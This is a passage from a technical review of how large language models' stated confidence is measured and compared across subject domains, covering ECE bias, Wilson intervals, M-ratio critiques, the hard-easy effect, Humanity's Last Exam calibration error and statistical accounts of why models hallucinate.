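This variation is roughly normal, and a normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap in each bin is therefore 0.80 × 0.08 ≈ 0.064. Because all ten bins have equal weight, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.064, or 6 percentage points. In repeated tests its ECE would usually fall between 0.03 and 0.09, and chance alone could easily make two domains tested this way differ by 4 points.

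For N questions in B equal bins, with accuracy a, the same steps give

expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × √(a(1 − a) × B / N).

This bias falls slowly as the test grows, and reaching 0.02 takes about 2,500 questions per domain. It is also larger when accuracy is lower. With 250 questions, it is about 0.035 at 95% accuracy and 0.08 at 60%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the same pattern for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, where the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A domain can therefore look worse calibrated only because it is harder or has fewer questions.

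According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias in estimated calibration error grows as the true error shrinks. In the simulations of *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022), estimated ECE fell as the test set grew, and the effect was strongest for well-calibrated models.

Binning can also hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin just as they do when subjects are pooled. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that, without sampling noise, the binned error never exceeds the true error.

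Some estimators reduce the upward bias. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* compared seven on a simulated, perfectly calibrated model, and the best practical one subtracts an estimate of the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction to the model's confidence and measures how much the correction helps on held-out data. A poor correction can only lower that estimate, whereas noise in the bins raises ordinary ECE.

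### Domains with three questions or two mistakes

A real difference between domains is hard to tell from noise when the domains contain few questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events. Nel tested five models on 300 questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the five, was right on all 3 "social" questions but on only 4 of the 11 about cryptocurrency.

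A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies compatible with such a result, and it works better on small samples than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". For a measured accuracy p on n questions, with z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 4 right answers out of 11, the interval is (0.538 ± 0.334) / 1.349, or 15% to 65%. For 3 out of 3, it is 44% to 100%. The intervals overlap, so the measured difference of 64 points is compatible with equal accuracy in the two categories.

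The model's low score on cryptocurrency, 4 right out of 11, could be noise. A model with its overall accuracy of 69% would get 4 or fewer right out of 11 only about 2.5% of the time. But the sample had 13 categories, and the chance that at least one of them would do this badly is as high as 28%. Anyone who picks out the worst category after seeing the results has to allow for the number of categories.

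Nel suggests that calibration gets worse in domains that are harder to predict or less common in training data. The category table doesn't support this, since it contains accuracy and Brier scores but no calibration error. The model was often wrong about cryptocurrency, but it was also unsure. Its Brier score there was 0.240, close to its overall 0.227 and slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every outcome a probability of 50%.

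For discrimination, the number of mistakes matters more than the number of questions. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) scored 20 models on the keep-or-withdraw test by the share of wrong answers they withdrew minus the share of right answers they withdrew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 points on a learning task and 93 on a task about comparing magnitudes, which Cacioli presents as the most dramatic domain difference in the study. However, Sonnet answered 97.7% of the 88 questions in the second task correctly, so it made only two mistakes. It must have withdrawn both to score 93. If it had kept one, it would have scored 43.

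### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Difficulty also affects discrimination. On an easy task, a person has strong evidence for most right answers, which makes those answers easier to tell from mistakes. Psychologists developed *meta-d′* and the *M-ratio* to separate the quality of someone's confidence from their ability at the task.

The calculation starts with a task that has two possible answers. Suppose a listener has to decide on each trial whether a faint tone was present. She says "yes" on 84% of trials with a tone and on 16% of trials without one. Her sensitivity, d′, is

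d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2,

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A listener who couldn't hear the tone at all would say "yes" equally often in both cases, and her d′ would be zero.

The listener also rates her confidence after each answer. If these ratings used all the evidence behind her answers, her d′ would determine how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings she actually gave. If her ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.2, her M-ratio is

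meta-d′ / d′ = 1.2 / 2 = 0.6.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that an M-ratio below 1 means confidence is less informative than the evidence behind the answers would allow. A ratio above 1 means confidence reflects information that the model didn't use in its answers.

The current version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, from July 2026, withdraws the M-ratio, which the paper originally used because it seemed ideal for comparing an easy domain with a hard one. An early version reported that the M-ratio reversed the ranking of four models by AUROC, but the measure is not well defined for open questions. A model asked for the capital of Australia isn't choosing between two alternatives, so there is no d′ to calculate. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives doesn't help, because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness,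 which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining variation between the models almost perfectly tracked whether confidence was more spread out among right answers or among wrong ones.

The same objection appears to apply to *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which reports M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92 for six models. The paper defines both d′ and meta-d′ by the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence threshold, so its M-ratios are weak evidence about how efficiently the models judge their own answers.

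### Science questions and a faulty grader

Cacioli's study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 open trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 short-answer factual questions from Natural Questions at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers across the four models. The study used token probability to measure confidence.

In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli now uses a measure from information theory:

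normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A score of 0 means that confidence is uninformative, and a score of 0.25 means that it removes a quarter of the uncertainty. The measure needs no two-way choice, so it works for open questions. These are the scores on TriviaQA:

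| Domain | Llama-3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B Base | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

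All four models score lowest in science and technology. They answered the same 634 science questions, so any peculiarity of that set would affect them all, and their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations. Cacioli gives an interval for each domain but doesn't directly test the differences between domains. The preregistered hypothesis about domains used the M-ratio, so the current analysis isn't the one originally planned. Still, natural science was also near the bottom in Cacioli's 33-model study, which used stated confidence, newer models and different questions. Together, the two studies make a real weakness in science more plausible than either would alone.

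The size of the difference between domains varies by model. Gemma-2's best score is more than three times its worst, while Llama-3 Base's is 1.3 times its worst. Gemma-2's scores for science and geography are nearly tied.

An earlier version of the study ranked geography as Gemma-2's weakest domain, but this changed when the grading was corrected. The original program often rejected a right answer if it was part of a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most. An apparent pattern in which more accurate models have less informative confidence also weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. About 18% of the answers the new grader rejects are right, and this rate differs between models.

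The same kind of error could create a false difference between domains. If correct answers tend to be long phrases in medicine and single names in geography, a strict grader will wrongly reject more of the medical answers. Confident correct answers then count as confident mistakes, so both calibration and discrimination look worse in medicine.

Researchers still have to choose a metric after dropping the M-ratio. AUROC and normalised information rank the four models identically, but a user who filters answers by confidence may prefer a different model. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raises accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3 Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2. Llama-3 Base gains more because its confidence is more informative, but Gemma-2's remaining answers are more accurate.

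### Round numbers and yes-or-no questions

The way researchers ask for confidence can change the result as much as their choice of metric. Dai and Wang asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

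Confidence this concentrated can't vary much between domains, so differences in calibration mainly reflect differences in accuracy, as they did for GPT-4o on MedQA and SimpleQA. Clustering also leaves most ECE bins nearly empty. This reduces the bias from chance but makes the result sensitive to whether an answer with a confidence of exactly 90 goes in the lower or upper bin.

Changing the scale doesn't stop models from clustering their confidence ratings near the top. They still did so when Dai and Wang allowed only values from 60 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 gave a better M-ratio than 0 to 100 for every model they tested, but an improvement in M-ratio is hard to interpret.

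The choice of threshold can also change the result. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) developed a check for whether a model's confidence is usable at a given threshold. With the threshold at 50, 24 of the 33 models in the MMLU study failed, mostly because they almost never reported confidence below 50, even when they were wrong. With the threshold between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 models passed on the same answers and confidence values.

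A model can do well when asked for a numeric confidence and badly when asked whether to keep or withdraw its answer, or the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, which makes its choices useless as a filter, yet its numeric confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. For three Gemma 3 models, the choices tracked correctness, but numeric confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the reversal, but it would still be a mistake to compare law and medicine using a yes-or-no question in one and a number in the other.

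A model can also report a different probability from the one requested. Nel asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", not the probability that the model's answer was right. Across 300 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "yes" 109 times and gave a probability of at least 50% 123 times, which is roughly consistent. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times but gave at least 50% 299 times, so it was probably rating its own answers. A confident and correct "no" would then count as a confident mistake. This probably inflated GPT-5.2's reported ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five models. Its average confidence of 80% was 15 points above its accuracy of 65%, so it still seems overconfident, but by much less than the ECE suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2's answers have a similar mismatch.

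### What a sound comparison needs

The number of questions should depend on the smallest difference worth detecting. If accuracy is near 80% in both domains, a study needs about 1,000 questions per domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in overconfidence. With 250 questions per domain, it can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, and with 100, only differences of about 16 points or more.

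Measuring discrimination precisely requires many wrong answers. Halving the width of the typical AUROC interval in the 33-model study would take about 80 wrong answers per domain instead of 20. In Cacioli's screening method, a model that keeps all of its wrong answers must have made at least 35 of them before the Wilson interval rules out a true keep rate of 90% or less. Accurate models make that many mistakes only on long tests.

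Researchers most need a confidence interval for the difference between domains, which they can get by resampling the questions in each domain many times and recalculating the difference each time. They should correct for the number of pairs they compare and, if they report ECE, use the same number of questions in each domain. A useful baseline is the ECE from simulated outcomes in which each answer's probability of being right equals the model's stated confidence.

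The questions from each domain should also be similar in difficulty and format. Researchers should use the same prompt throughout and have people check the grader in each domain. Otherwise, an apparent difference between law and mathematics may only reflect how hard the questions were. Researchers who are interested in the natural difference in difficulty can report the unmatched result alongside the matched one.

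Calibration and discrimination need to be reported separately for each domain, because pooled results can hide errors in opposite directions, as in the law and mathematics example. Average confidence minus accuracy is also worth reporting because it shows the direction of the error, and random gaps don't inflate it as they do ECE. Testing a second set of questions shows whether the result holds beyond the original sample. Across the 20 models that Cacioli tested on two samples of MMLU questions, overall AUROC correlated at 0.88 between the samples, but differences between domains need to be checked separately.

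## How does difficulty affect confidence?

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977. Language models show a similar pattern, which complicates comparisons between domains because a model will usually look more overconfident in the domain with harder questions.

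### A model that always says 90%

If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, it is underconfident by 5 points in a domain where it is right 95% of the time. It is overconfident by 30 points where it is right 60% of the time, and by 60 points where it is right 30% of the time. Its ECE rises from 5 points in the first domain to 60 in the last. GPT-4o shows a similar contrast between MedQA and SimpleQA.

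The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, whenever confidence changes less than accuracy. If accuracy is 40 points lower in one domain than in another but confidence is only 10 points lower, overconfidence is 30 points higher there.

Some real models come close to constant confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for their confidence on several sets of questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

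| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (SciQ) | 95.4% | 94.7% | −0.7 points | 4% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 91.9% | 85.8% | −6.1 | 10% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 78.6% | 90.6% | +12.0 | 12% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 38.4% | 89.5% | +51.2 | 52% |

The model's average confidence varies by 9 points across the four sets, while its accuracy varies by 57, so ECE alone doesn't show that its confidence is reliable in science but not in logic. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the domain. The logic puzzles were hard for this model, but DeepSeek-R1 got 95% of them right and had an ECE of 5%.

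### Predicting age at death

Question sets can differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. The task is easy when the margin is wide and the person is already old, and hard when the margin is one year.

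The researchers calculated the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a guess of age k with a margin of r years, it is

P(right) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r.

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person reaches age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. For a guess of 78 with a margin of five years, the sum covers ages 73 to 83. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. Both accuracy and difficulty are therefore known probabilities that don't depend on luck.

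Models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. On the hardest, which allowed a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. On the easiest, which allowed a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right.

To compare models, the researchers calculated how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a coefficient near 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty. The last column below shows how often a model's reasoning contained strong evidence that the model had memorised values from the life tables.

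| Model | Classified as | Accuracy | Confidence | Coefficient | Memorised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
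| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.0% |

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models did. Their average coefficient was 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the chat models, and their average ECE was 3.7%, compared with 15.0%. Most models in both groups came close to the best possible accuracy of 56.8%, so the difference was almost entirely in their confidence.

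It is less clear that reasoning caused the difference. Three of the five reasoning models often relied on memorised values, which makes it easy to state the right probability. The hard-easy effect persisted when the researchers excluded answers with any sign of memorisation, but this left at most 45 answers for each of those three models. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 are better evidence, because 692 of its answers remained and its coefficient was still 0.177.

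The classification of the models is also doubtful. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 97% right, like the best reasoning models, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 got only 42% and 45%. The two Claude models may have run without their extended reasoning mode, in which case something other than reasoning explains their low coefficients.

The advantage also did not extend to every task. When the researchers asked for confidence in answers they supplied, about half of which were deliberately false, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96%. On reading comprehension, o3 got 98% of the questions right but was underconfident by 22 percentage points.

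### Trivia with and without answer options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models on three sets of factual questions: SimpleQA (hard), FaVIQ (medium) and TriviaQA (easy). The models first answered without options. They then chose between the right answer and three distractors, which are plausible wrong answers, in this case written by GPT-4o-mini. The results for a strong and a weak model show the pattern:

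| Model and question set | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, with options | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 45.0% | 73.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56.2% | 31.5% | 81.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 7.1% | 95.6% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimpleQA | 4.8% | 81.0% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, FaVIQ | 30.9% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 67.4% | 22.1% | 78.9% | 11.3% |

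Without options, all nine models had their highest ECE on SimpleQA and their lowest on TriviaQA.

Adding answer options seems to improve calibration mainly by making questions easier. In Chhikara's SimpleQA results, it raised the nine models' average accuracy by 41 points and lowered their average ECE by 43 points. Nearly all of the drop in ECE would have occurred even if the models had stated the same confidence as before. Chhikara instead concludes that distractors help to recalibrate confidence, by analogy with psychological research in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives.

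The exception is strong models answering easy questions. On TriviaQA, adding answer options raised GPT-4o's ECE from 7.1% to 8.3% and GPT-4-turbo's from 2.5% to 4.8%, even though both models became more accurate. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence, but this can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. Its accuracy was 95.6% and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.4 points of its ECE. At least 3.9 points must come from underconfidence, as the hard-easy effect would predict.

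Chhikara also reports that miscalibration was especially persistent on questions about people. For example, one model answered with 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. Questions about people could have a higher ECE because models answer fewer of them correctly, so this finding is evidence of a problem specific to these questions only if accuracy is similar on other kinds of question.

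### A Dunning-Kruger effect in four models

The hard-easy effect compares questions, whereas the Dunning-Kruger effect compares people. Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their performance. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, argue that language models show a similar pattern. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks:

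| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.6% |

Kimi K2 was by far the least accurate and the most overconfident model. Its much larger ECE comes from its low accuracy, since both Gemini models were more confident on average. Among the other three models, lower accuracy didn't consistently go with worse calibration, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but better calibrated.

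The result for Kimi K2 is also hard to believe. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing randomly among the four options would score 25%. It scored 3.9% on TriviaQA, although the much smaller Llama-3-8B answered 67% of Chhikara's TriviaQA sample correctly. A fault in extracting or grading the answers would explain both scores better than a lack of ability.

The confidence values also have problems. Ghosh and Panday report a standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and take it as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the question. On a scale from 0 to 100, values with an average of 86 can't have a standard deviation above 35, so some of the recorded values must be wrong or outside the scale. The study is therefore weak evidence for a Dunning-Kruger effect.

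### How random error can produce the effect

Research on human judgement raises a statistical objection to the usual interpretation of the hard-easy effect. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* that random error in people's judgements can make them look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how researchers sort the data.

Suppose half of a model's questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model correctly classifies a question as easy or hard 75% of the time. It states 80% confidence on questions it classifies as easy and 60% on those it classifies as hard.

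| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right | 90% | 50% |
| Share given 80% confidence | 75% | 25% |
| Share given 60% confidence | 25% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 75% | 65% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −15 points | +15 points |

This model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. Three quarters of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are to easy questions and one quarter are to hard ones, so it is right on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of them. By the same calculation, it is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence. Yet a researcher who separates the easy questions from the hard ones will find a hard-easy effect, with the model underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones.

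Random error in stated confidence can also make a model look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, because confidence can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the error is 20 points, too high or too low equally often. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right, the model states either 75% or 100%, which averages 87.5%. If the chance is 5%, it states either 0% or 25%, which averages 12.5%.

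Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to such effects. They also pointed out that difficulty and overconfidence are usually calculated from the same test score. Researchers call a test hard because people scored badly on it, then subtract that score from confidence to calculate overconfidence. An unlucky score therefore makes the test look harder and the people look more overconfident. A model with 80% confidence and 80% true accuracy could easily score 72% on one test of 25 questions and 88% on another. It would then seem overconfident by 8 points on the "hard" test and underconfident by 8 on the "easy" one.

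These objections mostly don't apply to LifeEval. It takes difficulty from the life tables, not from the models' scores, so luck can't affect both measures. Each question includes the margin, so a model doesn't have to guess which questions are hard. The end of the scale can't explain much either. If errors were equally large in both directions, as in the example above, they would have to be about 59 points to turn a true chance of 9.6% into an average confidence of 34.2%. Claude Haiku 3's coefficient of 0.996 means that it hardly used the margin, which is a systematic failure. Michael and colleagues still consider noisy confidence the simplest explanation of the effect in general.

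The objection about luck doesn't apply to Chhikara's results, because SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, enough that chance moves measured accuracy by less than a point. But the models may still have failed to recognise which questions were hard. Ghosh and Panday's four-model comparison can't rule out this possibility, because it doesn't vary difficulty independently of accuracy.

This overconfidence can still do harm. Someone who asks the perfectly calibrated model in the example only hard questions will see an average confidence of 65% but get right answers half the time. But random error undermines the conclusion that a model has a special bias on hard questions, or in the domains where they are common.

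### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Selecting questions that models get wrong can also make them look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test of only those 200 questions, its accuracy would be 0% and its calibration error would be 80 percentage points.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similarly built benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions on mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the organisers considered an exact-answer question only if several leading models failed on it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test and went on to human review.

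When the benchmark appeared in January 2025, the models the organisers tested had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. Scale Labs calls this strong evidence that the models confabulate. But the organisers had used some of these models to filter the questions, which weakens the evidence, at least for those models.

The benchmark's calibration error is based on the confidence that models state. It is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The table shows how this error has changed, using averages for the five most accurate models on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025 and on the Scale Labs version in autumn 2026. The 2026 figures leave out Claude Sonnet 5.5, for which Scale Labs gives no calibration error.

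| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| First models, January 2025 | below 10% | above 80% |
| Top five, August 2025 | 20.9% | 53.2% |
| Top five, autumn 2026 | 47.3% | 39.8% |

Over the whole period, calibration error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose. It fell faster than accuracy rose until August 2025, but since then it has fallen by only 13 points while accuracy has risen by 26. On the 2026 leaderboard, the least accurate model has an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, while the most accurate has 54.8% and 39%. A model that stated 93% confidence in every answer would have calibration errors of 90% and 38% at those accuracies. Much of the apparent progress in calibration could therefore have come from models getting more answers right, rather than getting better at judging whether their answers are right.

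Errors in the benchmark add to the measured overconfidence. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked all 2,500 questions, confirming 668, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. For the seven models with full results, the corrections to the text-only questions raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points and lowered calibration error by 8.9, while average confidence hardly changed. A wrong answer key thus has the same effect as a harder question or an overly strict grader. The measured effect of the corrections may be slightly too large because language models suggested some of them, although experts made the final decisions.

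Accuracy on corrected questions rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science. Differences in calibration between subjects on the original benchmark would therefore partly reflect differences in the quality of their answer keys.

Difficulty doesn't fully determine calibration. On the autumn 2026 leaderboard, the second-place model and third-place Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. Because both models took the same test and scored similarly, neither question difficulty nor errors in the answer key can easily explain the 31-point difference.

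## Why is the same model reliable in one domain and not in another?

A model often looks more overconfident in one domain than in another because its accuracy is lower there while its confidence is about the same. This doesn't explain why its confidence stays the same, or why it separates right answers from wrong ones better in some subjects than in others. The proposed causes involve the training data, the kind of task, the model's internal signals and the training that follows pretraining. Each can explain a difference between domains only if it affects them unequally.

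### Birthdays that appear once in the training data

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Pretraining minimizes log loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. If each question has two possible answers, lowering the confidence to 60% cuts the expected log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should make such a simple correction if questions of this kind make up a reasonable share of the training text.

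Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are harder, because no rule connects one person's birthday to another's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) works out how often a well-calibrated base model must get such facts wrong. Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three obscure people. If someone removes a statement at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine don't mention that person. By the same reasoning, about 30% of new birthday statements from the same source will be about people missing from the training text. If a model imitates the source, about 30% of its birthday statements will also be about such people, and nearly all of these will be wrong because there are 365 possible dates.

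Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". For birthdays, their result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain a fact seen only once, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures miscalibration. The result holds with a probability of at least 99%. If s is 20% and δ is zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least 19% with a billion examples, but only 8% with a million. The researchers' summary that such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

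Kalai and Vempala's argument implies that error rates differ between subjects. They see no statistical reason for a model to get 572 < 120,523 wrong, because the inequality follows from rules that the model can learn. They also see none for it to get the titles of published articles wrong, because those titles usually appear in several places. Models still make both kinds of mistake, but for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

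The rarity of a fact explains why a model gets it wrong better than it explains why the model is overconfident. A model that gave each of the 365 dates in a year an equal probability would be perfectly calibrated, with 0.3% confidence in its answer and a 0.3% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of expressing doubt because of the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. The incentive is the same in every domain, but it reduces reliability most in the domains the model knows least about.

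The rare-fact argument is difficult to check on a commercial model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) notes that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is usually unknown. The study favours this form of the argument because researchers can change how often facts appear in their own models' training data.

Translating questions can partly test whether scarce training text harms calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after questions were translated into an underrepresented language. Most changes in expected calibration error (ECE) were small and within the margin of error. GPT-5.4's calibration hardly changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's got somewhat worse on factual recall. A shortage of text in a language therefore doesn't seem to harm calibration much by itself, but translation can't test what happens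 when the fact itself is rare.

### Asking 20 models whether they can answer

A model's confidence in a wrong answer varies with the kind of mistake. *Beyond Calibration* measured confidence before and after the models worked on each question. Confidence was highest for hallucinations, at 0.837 before and 0.758 after. It was lowest for reasoning failures, where it also varied more between the two measurements. Confidence for knowledge gaps was in between and often fell after the model answered. This comparison is descriptive because it classifies mistakes after they happen.

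When a model answers from memory, the consistency of its sampled answers can be a poor substitute for its stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found this on TriviaQA for two model families, which often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. When the answer is in a supplied passage, the model can check its answer against the text, so Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why errors must occur.

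Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only a general sense of what is difficult. They took questions from six benchmarks and asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each one, yes or no. One benchmark was SQuAD, a reading test, but the researchers removed the passages so that models had to rely on memory.

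They analysed the responses with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scales that could explain many responses. Suppose model A says yes to the four easiest of five questions, and model B says yes only to the easiest two. They disagree on two questions, but one scale of difficulty explains both models' responses, because A says yes up to a higher difficulty than B. A second scale is needed if each model says yes to some questions that the other declines.

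On SQuAD, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, so the models largely agreed about which facts were hard to recall. The leading scale was weaker on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks. The mathematics benchmarks had no dominant scale, but the method's assumptions failed on mathematics and scientific coding, and Moran and Whiting treat those factor results as exploratory.

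A shared sense of difficulty is useful only if it matches the questions that models get wrong. The table shows the correlation between the main confidence scale and the main performance scale. A question is contested if between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right.

| Benchmark | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD without passages | 0.59 | 0.23 |
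| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
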